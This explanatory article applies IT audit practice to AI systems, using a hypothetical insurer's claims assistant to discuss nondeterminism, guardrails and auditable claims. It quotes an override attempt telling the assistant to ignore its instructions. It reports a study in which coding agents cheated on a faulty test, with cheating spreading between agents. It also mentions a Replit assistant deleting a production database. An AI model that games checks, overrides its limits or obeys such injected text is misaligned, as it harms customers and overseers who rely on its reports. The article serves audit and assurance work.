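# Auditing AI systems: the evidence an auditor needs beyond policies, configurations and logs

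## How an IT audit gathers and judges evidence

An IT audit independently examines whether the controls over an organisation's computer systems are well designed and work in practice. A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem, such as a password rule, a nightly backup or a second signature on a large payment. Management chooses and runs the controls. The auditor gathers evidence about them and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

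Those people differ from audit to audit. US law requires the managers of public companies to assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an independent auditor must attest to that assessment. Investors use the accounts to decide where to put their money. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, warned that many of these audits rested on too little evidence. The board's 2010 inspections covered 309 audits at the large firms. In 46 of them, or 15 percent, the auditor had signed an opinion on the company's controls without enough suitable evidence, and in 39 of those 46 the opinion on the accounts also lacked support.

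Government auditors do similar work on public agencies. In the US they can use *FISCAM* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual. Boards, regulators and customers now want something comparable for AI systems. AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence so that others can rely on a claim about an AI system, and it takes much of its logic from IT audit.

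### Design and operation

Suppose an insurer uses a program to calculate the payment on each claim. Programmers often change the program to fix errors or add new types of policy. The insurer has a rule that no change goes live until someone other than the programmer has tested it and the head of claims systems has approved it. GAO points out that without such a rule, someone could leave out a security feature, by accident or on purpose, or add malicious code.

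Design effectiveness is whether the rule would meet its aim if it worked as described. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for audits of controls over financial reporting, the auditor judges this assuming that the people who operate the control have the authority and competence it requires. The auditor reads the written procedure, talks to the programmers and follows one real change from request to release, which is called a walkthrough. Any flaw found this way is in the rule itself. For example, the procedure might let programmers release urgent changes without approval and decide for themselves which changes are urgent. An untested change could then reach the payment program even if everyone followed the procedure.

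Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked as described over the period examined. To test it, the auditor needs a list of every change that went live during the year, preferably from the production system, because a list from the approval system would omit changes that nobody submitted for approval. The auditor picks some changes from the list, looks for the test results and approval of each, and checks that someone entitled to approve the change did so before its release. GAO treats implementation, which is whether the control exists and is in use, as a separate matter. A well-written procedure that nobody put into practice would fail the implementation test.

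The auditor should also treat approvals with some suspicion. PCAOB staff warned that a manager's sign-off on a review of financial figures is, by itself, little or no evidence that the review works. The same holds when a head of systems approves forty changes in one afternoon. The auditor has to find out what the approver looked at, and it helps to know whether the approver ever sent a change back.

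The PCAOB requires the auditor to test a control directly. The auditor can't infer that the control works because no errors turned up in the accounts, since it may be that no programmer happened to make a bad change. A single missed approval does not necessarily mean the control is ineffective, but the auditor has to work out what it implies about the other approvals. Concluding that a control fails generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

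### General IT controls and application controls

Approval of changes is one of the general IT controls, which cover many programs at once. These controls are usually divided into managing access to systems, managing changes to them, and managing IT operations, a division that ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, takes from the international auditing standard ISA 315. Access controls determine who can log in and what they can do. The auditor looks for former employees whose accounts still work and for IT staff with more rights than their jobs require. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* lists such excess rights among IT staff as a risk because they break down the separation of duties between people who are supposed to check one another. Operations controls cover the daily running of the machines, including backups and recovery from failures.

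These controls have to work at every layer of a system. At the database layer, according to the Australian standards board AUASB (2021), they typically guard against someone altering financial records directly or with a script. An approval screen in the payment program gives little protection if a database administrator can change the payee's account number in the database itself.

An application control is part of a single program and acts on the data that program processes. The payment program might refuse any payment above the policy limit, or hold a claim that it has already paid. Software applies such a rule the same way to every claim, so auditors can, under certain conditions, reuse an earlier year's test of an automated control. But they can do this only if the code hasn't changed. If a programmer can edit the payment limit without approval, a successful test in March is not evidence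 that the control worked in June. A weakness in the general controls can therefore make many application controls unreliable at once.

Many controls depend on both a person and a computer-generated report. For example, a manager reads a monthly report of large payments and questions the unusual ones, which GAO calls a user control. If the report leaves out a category of payments, even a careful manager will miss them, so the auditor has to test the report too. PCAOB inspectors found that some audit firms selected such controls for testing but never tested the logic of the queries that produced the reports.

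### How much evidence, and how good

The rules for judging this material come from the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which the board wrote for audits of companies' financial statements. An auditor of a chatbot does not have to follow it, but it is useful because few texts explain the logic of evidence as clearly. The same logic applies to AI systems if we replace assertions in the accounts with claims about the system.

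The board defines audit evidence as all the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. For example, if an auditor finds forty approved changes and one unapproved release, the unapproved release is evidence just as the approved changes are.

Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises, and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence rises. But more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. If one programmer claims never to skip the approval step, hearing the same from nine others adds very little.

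The quality of evidence consists of its relevance and reliability. Relevance is how closely the evidence relates to what the auditor wants to know. It depends on whether the test addresses the control directly, when the auditor carries it out, and how detailed the information is. For example, a certificate for the locks on the insurer's data centre, even if genuine, has no bearing on whether anyone tests program changes. A test of approvals from two years ago is related to program changes but covers the wrong period.

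Reliability is how far the auditor can trust the evidence, given where it came from and how the auditor got hold of it. The PCAOB offers some general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
- An original document is more reliable than a copy or a scan, which is only as good as the controls over the copying.
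- The company's own information is more reliable where its controls over that information work, which is one more reason to test the general IT controls.

The rules can conflict. Suppose an outside laboratory tests some software for the insurer, and the insurer forwards the laboratory's report to the auditor as a PDF. The source is independent, but the insurer held the report before the auditor received it. The auditor therefore has to learn how the insurer received and kept the file, and then either test whether anyone there altered it or test the controls over its handling. If the laboratory attached restrictions or disclaimers, the auditor has to consider how far they weaken the report. If the report conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

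### How auditors obtain evidence

Five procedures matter most for IT controls. The table applies them to the insurer's change approvals.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the head of claims systems how approval works | The answer may be mistaken, hopeful or out of date |
| Observation | Watches someone approve a change | The evidence covers that moment only, and people may take more care with an auditor in the room |
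| Inspection | Reads the test results and approvals for selected changes | A record can exist without the work behind it |
| Recalculation | Adds up again the counts of approved and unapproved changes in a management report | The sums can be right and the underlying list incomplete |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats the tests on a selected change and compares the outcome with the recorded one | The auditor has repeated the work for the selected changes only |

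The PCAOB also describes confirmation, a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor, and analytical procedures, which compare figures with the values the auditor expects.

For tests of controls, the PCAOB ranks four of the procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. Inquiry alone does not support a conclusion that a control is effective. The one exception is that asking whether anything has changed might be enough when the auditor has already tested a low-risk control and only needs to cover the time left until year end. The board's inspectors found a team that had misused this exception by applying it to higher-risk controls over a six-month period.

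When a supplier does part of a company's work, the company's auditor often has no access to the machines involved. The auditor can then use a report from the supplier's own auditor, test the company's checks on what the supplier delivers, or test the controls at the supplier. Under PCAOB rules, a report that only describes the supplier's controls, without tests and their results, is not evidence that those controls operate effectively. A report that includes tests may still cover the wrong months, or controls the company does not depend on.

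### Models, weights, prompts and guardrails

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, once advised them to treat AI as they had treated cloud computing when it was new, by concentrating on governance and on how systems fit together. It said they did not need to audit the algorithms. By ISACA's own account, no AI-specific regulations or standards existed at the time. An auditor who wants evidence of how an AI system behaves needs to know a little more about what is inside it.

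*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or text generation. Most models today learn from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, often billions of numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. The weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. An auditor can find the line of code in the payment program that enforces the policy limit, but a file of weights has no such line.

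Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

A prompt is the input a model receives. In a business setting, it usually includes the company's own instructions, and often some documents, along with the customer's question. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. This changes the model's weights, so test results from before the fine-tuning apply to a model the company no longer uses.

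Customers usually deal with a system in which the developer has joined one or more models to other components, such as a chat window and a customer database. One component may be a guardrail, which is a filter, classifier or rule around the model that is meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". The guard models in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sort incoming prompts this way and also check the main model's answers before the user sees them. These guard models are add-ons, so anyone who holds the main model's weights can easily run it without them.

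### The insurer's claims assistant

The hypothetical insurer with the payment program also runs a claims assistant on its website, where customers ask about the status of their claim or which document is still missing. The assistant handles one million requests a month. About 100 of these, or one in ten thousand, are attempts to obtain another customer's data. For example, someone enters a neighbour's policy number or tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and print the last file it read.

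The insurer uses a vendor's model to write the answers and pays to access it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this arrangement with a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's AI. The insurer sends each prompt to the vendor over an API and receives an answer, while the vendor keeps the weights. The guardrail is an open-weight classifier that the insurer downloaded and runs on its own servers. It checks every request before it reaches the vendor's model and blocks those it classes as attempts to get at someone else's data.

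The auditor can therefore copy the classifier and run it independently, but can reach the vendor's model only through the API and must ask the vendor for anything else. The insurer has the usual controls around both, including an approval procedure for changes to the assistant, a list of people who may alter the classifier's settings, and a log of requests. The insurer's board has asked the auditor whether the assistant prevents one customer from seeing another's data.

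## Which assumptions of IT audit fail for AI systems

IT auditors save a lot of work because ordinary software is repeatable. If the insurer's payment program refuses a claim above the policy limit today, it will refuse the same claim tomorrow. An auditor who has tested the limit once can spend the remaining time checking who can change it. But a customer who asks the claims assistant the same question twice may get two different answers. Several IT audit practices depend on repeatability or something close to it, and they fail to different degrees for AI systems.

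### That one test can stand for later years

The PCAOB lets auditors reuse an earlier year's test of an automated control, a practice it calls benchmarking. It allows this because fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The first test serves as the baseline, and the auditor need not repeat it in later years if the general IT controls still work and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed.

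This reasoning also depends on an unchanged program doing the same thing with the same input, a premise that hardly needed stating when the board adopted the standard in 2007. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates the probability of every possible token, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

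In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to varying load on the vendor's servers. The servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at this setting.

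Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured the effect on financial tasks, running each task 16 times at each setting. At temperature 0, two small models with 7 to 8 billion weights gave identical output every time, while a model with 120 billion weights was consistent in only 12.5 percent of runs (confidence interval 3.5 to 36 percent). The study tested five models, too few to show that size is the cause, and it counted a difference of one character as a mismatch. The insurer's models differ in a similar way, since it runs a classifier on its own servers and rents a model that is probably much larger. It also has more control over the classifier. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a way to make output repeatable on a company's own machines, which slows them by about 34 percent on average, but the insurer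 can't impose this method on the vendor's servers.

Rewording or reformatting a prompt can also change a model's output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially shifted a model's performance, although the meaning stayed the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), an older small model at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and in 57 percent when the wording changed.

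The same answer can be worded differently, so it is more useful to know whether the outcome changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from spring 2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real customers. Many models did worse on the reworded tasks, although most handled technical faults such as database timeouts well.

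Suppose a request makes the claims assistant reveal a neighbour's claim in one run out of fifty. An auditor who tries it once has a 98 percent chance of seeing a refusal. If the runs are independent, someone who sends it fifty times has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting the data at least once. A single test therefore can't establish a baseline, even for the day of the test.

The PCAOB lists three factors for deciding whether a control suits benchmarking: how closely the control matches a defined program, how stable the application is, and whether there is a reliable report of when programmers last compiled the code into the running program. The table applies these factors to the insurer.

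| Risk factor | Payment limit | Guardrail classifier | Vendor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined program | A few lines of code | One file of weights and a threshold for blocking, but no line that contains the rule | None: a refusal depends on the weights, the insurer's instructions and the documents in the prompt |
| Stability | Occasional approved changes | Weights stay the same until the insurer replaces them, but staff can move the threshold | Prompts and retrieved documents change daily, and the vendor may update the model |
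| Proof of no change | Compilation dates | A hash, which is a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does | Mostly the vendor's word |

The vendor's model does badly on all three. The PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on data outside the program, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. For the assistant, that data includes everything the insurer puts in the prompt, and a claim file may well contain a letter from someone the insurer doesn't know. As for updates, Cohere's documentation page *predictable outputs* warns customers that internal changes to a model may undo the setting that makes its output repeatable. Even proof that the weights are the same would not be enough. Khatchadourian and Franco recount that Claude produced random anomalies in 2025, only at certain batch sizes, because of a compiler fault in the software that picks the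 tokens.

According to the PCAOB, purchased software is normally a good candidate for benchmarking because a customer who cannot alter the source code is unlikely to have changed the program. The insurer can't alter a rented model either, but the vendor can, without sending the insurer anything new. The PCAOB's advice on outside suppliers fits better. If a long time has passed since the supplier's controls were last tested, the auditor asks management about notices from the supplier, changes to the contract and errors in the supplier's work, but this helps only if the vendor announces its updates.

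The classifier comes much closer to qualifying, since the insurer holds the file and can show that it hasn't changed. But the PCAOB also tells auditors to ask whether business conditions have changed. Its example is a control designed on the assumption that all amounts are positive, which stops working once negative amounts appear. New ways of phrasing an attack can likewise make a classifier ineffective. The unchanged file may treat old requests exactly as before, but attackers can send new ones, so a test from March is weak evidence of how the classifier handles an attack first tried in May.

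### That the settings show the behaviour

An AI system's settings are weaker evidence of how it will behave than a conventional program's settings. If a payment program's limit is set to 10,000, the auditor can expect it to refuse a payment of 10,001. A careful auditor still tries one, but the setting is already decent evidence.

*Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (Agno, 2026) reports that Agno's software for building AI agents used to silently discard a temperature of 0 when it called a Claude model. The model then ran at the default, which is near 1.0, the top of the range. An auditor who inspected the configuration would have seen a 0 and concluded that the developers had kept randomness to a minimum. Agno has corrected the error, which was an ordinary programming mistake that any software can have, but such mistakes are harder to notice in a system whose answers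 vary anyway.

Many of the most important settings in an AI system are instructions written in ordinary language. For example, the insurer's prompt tells the vendor's model never to reveal one customer's data to another. This instruction is only one input to the model, so it makes a disclosure less likely without ruling it out, whereas code that forbids a payment prevents it. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The prompt therefore shows the auditor what the insurer wanted, but the auditor has to send the assistant requests to find out what it does. The guardrail also has to be tested this way, because its configuration shows that it is switched on and where the threshold is, but not which requests fall above or below that threshold.

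Some restrictions around the model are still ordinary code. If a program checks who has logged in and gives the assistant only that customer's file, the auditor can read the program, test it and perhaps benchmark it. It helps to find out early which restrictions the insurer enforces in code and which depend on how the model responds to instructions.

### That a deviation is easy to recognise

Any two auditors will agree that a program change without an approval is a deviation, but they may disagree considerably about whether a conversation with an AI system contains one.

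Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding an email and arranging a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. Across these 1,140 runs, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The details they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time. Agents got 90 percent of runs right where their choice of tools was consistent and 61 percent where it was not, but differences in the details had no clear connection with success. An auditor who treats every change of wording as a deviation will therefore report many that don't matter and may overlook a serious one, such as a run that opened the wrong customer's file.

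Checking an AI system's answers against a key is unreliable if the key contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues used an airline test that originally had 50 tasks. They kept only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. The models were clearly more accurate on the 26 remaining tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also checked for breaches of privacy. Under their rule, an agent may share personal data with customers about their own accounts but may not expose another customer's data. If the insurer adopted that rule, it would still face hard cases. For example, a husband might ask about a joint policy and the assistant might mention his wife's hospital visit, or the assistant might confirm that a policy number exists without saying whose it is. The insurer and the auditor have to agree on how to judge such cases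 before testing, or whoever grades the answers will make the rule after seeing the results.

### That parts tested alone predict the whole

An IT auditor can test the payment program, the database and the approval system separately and then combine the results, with some extra attention to the connections between them. For the assistant, separate tests of the classifier and the vendor's model don't show how many attempts to get at someone else's data will get past both. Suppose each stops 90 of 100 attempts when tested alone. About one of the month's 100 attempts will get past both if they fail independently, but ten will if both fail on the same attempts.

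Language models pose another problem because their behaviour depends on what else is in their input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem and tests for its code, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent acted honestly if it failed the faulty test or reported it, and cheated if it made its code pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

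Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

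An auditor who reviews a configuration can miss an instruction that leads agents to cheat. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the teams' prompt, which told agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their prompt included the sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file and a prompt without it. Someone reviewing the prompt would have had little reason to object to the sentence.

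In another experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer as a control to read each submission. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so an auditor who tested only the reviewer would have recorded a success rate above 99 percent. But the cheats stayed in the shared file, almost always labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent at that later point. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent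 of other agents.

The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Even with such a precise rule, cheating was hard to count at first. In the first experiment, 22 percent of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were not confirmed as cheats.

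The result shows that a test of a model by itself can miss a large change in behaviour caused by what the model reads in use. The 94 percent figure doesn't estimate how often the insurer's assistant leaks data, because the assistant is not a team of programmers. The vendor ran its tests without the insurer's instructions and claim files. If the assistant can also read notes from earlier conversations, it might follow the precedent of a note in which an employee gave out a relative's details. The auditor should therefore test the assembled assistant, with realistic files and conversations of realistic length.

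Tests of full AI systems seem to be rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 57.3 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system. The paper also describes an audit of skin cancer software that was presented as an audit of AI systems, although it measured only the models.

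### Whether auditors need new standards

Few people in this debate deny that auditors have to examine an AI system's behaviour, but they disagree about whether the profession's existing rules can support that work. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, thinks ISAE 3000 can. This is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It defines who is responsible for the subject, who examines it and who relies on the report. It also requires the auditor to be independent and the criteria for judging the subject to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A claim that a hiring system is fair therefore has to be restated as something an auditor can examine, such as whether it selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance.

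Brown's evidence is the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the audit firms could answer procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because criteria were largely missing and each firm had to develop its own. Brown concludes that the framework worked and that the field should now develop criteria. Brown's firm, BABL AI, had campaigned for the Commission to use ISAE 3000, so this is not a neutral account. The example also slightly weakens Brown's argument, because auditors could already assess procedures before they were asked to audit AI.

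Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* urges auditors to start now with the skills they have. In its fictional example, an auditor re-enters old loan applications into a scoring system and checks that the scores and decisions come out the same. This should work for the insurer's classifier if the insurer makes its output repeatable. An auditor who ran the same test on the assistant's conversations would find a mismatch nearly every time. The article does accept that existing frameworks don't fully fit AI systems and that auditors may need data scientists and lawyers on the team.

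*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a deeper difference. Existing regimes for nuclear power, medicines and financial statements deal with engineered systems whose principles people understand well, it argues, while the most advanced AI systems are less well understood. It proposes a new kind of audit that would examine how well the staff involved understand the system. Other papers take intermediate positions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rules that adapt faster than those of financial audit, but would keep institutions such as oversight bodies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) would borrow from finance and health care to develop methods that quantify the uncertainty of a result.

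The missing criteria, once written, will also need to meet Brown's conditions for suitability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) points to audits of hiring software under a New York City law, which may meet the law's requirements and still assess bias incompletely. Such an audit can make a poor system look trustworthy.

Work now called AI auditing often lacks the features that Brown takes for granted. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that conducted or proposed an audit of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Over half did not specify who the auditor was. Nearly three quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". An evaluation measures a system, while an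 audit adds an independent person who judges the measurements against agreed criteria and answers for the conclusion. The review offers little evidence of what large audit firms do today, because it covers only this one kind of audit, about two thirds of the documents were proposals, and the database searches date from November 2024.

The dispute matters less to the insurer's auditor than it might seem. The auditor can use ISAE 3000's rules on independence, evidence and reporting right away. But ISAE 3000 doesn't specify how many times to run a request or how much variation is acceptable. Brown concedes that these questions have no settled answers, and a new kind of audit would have to answer them too.

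### What auditors already know how to do

An experienced auditor could object that AI is less unusual than this suggests. Auditors have always dealt with controls that vary, because people carry out most of the older ones. The PCAOB says that internal control depends on human diligence and is open to lapses in judgment. A manager who reviews large claims may read the same file differently on different days, so the auditor takes a sample, counts the mistakes and decides whether the control is good enough. Auditors also examine controls over management's estimates when nobody knows the right figure yet, such as the future cost of claims that customers have already made. Where auditors lack the time or skill, the PCAOB lets them use the work of other people who are competent and objective, though the auditor must do more of the work personally as the risk rises.

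Most of this objection is right.

 

Auditors could replace benchmarking by treating the model like a human control and testing it afresh in every period, with many runs. The overall results can be steady even when single answers are not. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeats of a test with 1,540 questions gave overall scores that differed by only 0.84 percentage points. Correct answers were common in that test, at about 78 percent. A rare outcome, such as a leak that occurs once in fifty runs, takes more effort to measure.

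The comparison between an AI assistant and a person fails in some respects. An auditor can ask a manager why a claim was approved and check the explanation against the documents the manager had. A model can also produce an explanation, but Vaid notes that its written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour. The assistant may also have written some of the records the auditor would use to check that explanation. A user can rephrase the same request to the assistant fifty times until it succeeds, which few managers face. Any customer who discovers a weakness in the assistant can exploit it, and if only one request in ten thousand is an attack, a random sample of the log would probably miss it.

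General IT controls remain necessary. If an administrator can change the classifier's threshold or the assistant's instructions without approval, the insurer may no longer be using the system that was tested, however extensive the testing. The auditor still has to test access and change controls, as for any other program, and confirm that the tested version is the one customers use.

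## Turning claims into tests and deciding what records to demand

The insurer tells customers that its claims assistant protects their data. No evidence could contradict that sentence, because it doesn't specify which version of the assistant it covers, what counts as protection or how many failures would be too many. The auditor therefore starts by rewriting it as a claim that could turn out to be false, before asking for logs or sending the assistant any requests.

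### Writing a claim that could be false

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proposes minimum requirements for making claims about agents auditable. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. A claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The company and the auditor have to agree on all four before anyone looks at the records, and the auditor has to be able to obtain those records.

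In Zhao's invented example, a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao's worksheet turns this into a testable claim about emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the exact file, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission beforehand. This claim is weaker than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one person approve a whole batch at once. The worksheet keeps the original sentence at the top so readers can see what was dropped.

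The insurer needs two claims, because "protects" could refer to how well the assistant resists attacks or to what has actually happened:

- The test claim: in tests during March, version 12 of the assistant, with the classifier, instructions and settings that customers get, disclosed another customer's personal data in no more than 1 percent of runs. The tests used an agreed set of attacks and sent each one 50 times.
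- The history claim: from 1 January to 31 March, the assistant did not give any customer another customer's personal data.

The auditor can settle the test claim by running the tests, but needs records of past conversations to check the history claim. One confirmed leak contradicts the history claim, whereas the test claim allows for a few.

The insurer sets the 1 percent threshold, and the auditor should make sure the board understands what it means in practice. The assistant faces about 100 attempts a month, so a 1 percent rate means roughly one leak a month if real attackers succeed about as often as the test attacks. If the board finds this unacceptable, it needs a lower threshold, and the auditor then needs more test runs. Both claims also need the written rule for hard cases such as the joint policy.

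A company could keep narrowing a claim until it is certain to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that verification has little value if the company's claims are trivial, and recommends that auditors also assess companies against outside standards and good practice.

### Choosing the criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 may be the outside AI standard that companies mention most readily. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes it with guidance that organisations mainly use internally. A certificate is decent evidence that the insurer assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but the certifier examined the management system and may never have sent the claims assistant a request.

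ISO/IEC 42006 is one step further removed from the assistant, since it covers the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. It requires these bodies to be impartial, but according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), it has no rules on whether the auditor's AI tools share the weaknesses of the audited system, or on whether someone could have tampered with the evidence.

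ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard that Brown recommends, can cover an individual system. Before accepting the work, the auditor has to ask whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained. Zhao's four elements are adapted from these preconditions. If the vendor refuses to provide any record of which model version it served, the auditor should find this out before signing the contract, then drop or rewrite the claim that depends on that record. ISAE 3000 doesn't supply the criteria themselves, so the 1 percent still has to come from another source.

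The most detailed list of things to check is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. AICM stands for the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. An application provider builds a product on top of a model, as the insurer does. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers the vendor. Both documents list the audit steps for each control.

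Some of the steps are demanding. For model providers, the auditor obtains a full inventory of the models developed or changed during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment records. For application providers, the auditor obtains any existing assurance reports and checks whether AI risks were in their scope. But in most of the application security steps, the auditor verifies that a process exists, confirms that staff follow it and reviews the results. For the harmful-input filter, the auditor confirms that the company runs adversarial tests periodically and reviews how well the filter works. The guidelines don't set a minimum share of attacks that the filter must stop. An insurer could satisfy every step for this control with a filter that misses a third of attacks, as long as it documented the misses and was working on them.

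The insurer's auditor can combine these sources, using ISAE 3000 to govern the engagement, the alliance's guidelines to avoid overlooking a control, and the insurer's rewritten claims to set the thresholds. The auditor can also file a 42001 certificate as evidence about management.

### Matching evidence to claims

The auditor next lists, for each claim, what the usual IT audit evidence would establish and what is still missing.

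| Claim | What a policy, configuration or log shows | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| In tests, the assistant disclosed another customer's data in at most 1 percent of runs | The policy forbids disclosure, and the configuration shows that the guardrail is on | Repeated attacks on the assembled assistant, graded by rules agreed beforehand |
| No customer received another customer's data from January to March | The assistant's log shows the conversations it recorded | An independent count of conversations, the database's record of which files the assistant opened, and a review of what it wrote |
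| The classifier checks every request before the vendor's model sees it | The configuration sends requests through the classifier | The classifier's log matched against the vendor's record of requests received |
| The classifier in use is the approved one | The change record names a version | A comparison of the file on the server with the approved file |
| The vendor still serves the model that the insurer tested | The configuration names a model, and the contract promises notice of changes | The vendor's version records, its model documentation and fresh tests |
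| A manager approves every change to the instructions | The approval system holds a ticket for each change | Each approval tied to the exact text that went live |
| The insurer knows every component of the assistant | The purchasing list names the suppliers | A bill of materials checked against the running system |
| Outside experts tried to break the assistant | The contract and the summary report show that work took place | The attempts themselves, with the version tested and the results |

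The configuration in the third row may be correct while a forgotten test page sends requests straight to the vendor. The auditor can find such a gap by comparing two counts. If the classifier's log shows that it passed 998,000 requests in March and the vendor received 998,400, then 400 requests either avoided the classifier or went missing from its log. The auditor also has to check the reverse, since the log could contain requests that the vendor never received.

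The row on approvals is subtler because a recorded approval may not satisfy the policy. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and file, so the click doesn't satisfy the policy. At the insurer, a ticket reading "update assistant instructions, approved" has the same weakness if the programmer could still edit the text after the manager approved it.

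Records can't settle every claim, even when they are complete. Zhao's example is the rule "discloses no identifying information", since no log field shows whether an answer identified someone. A person, or a model whose accuracy the auditor has checked, has to read the answers and decide. Both of the insurer's main claims require this reading, so the auditor should budget for it.

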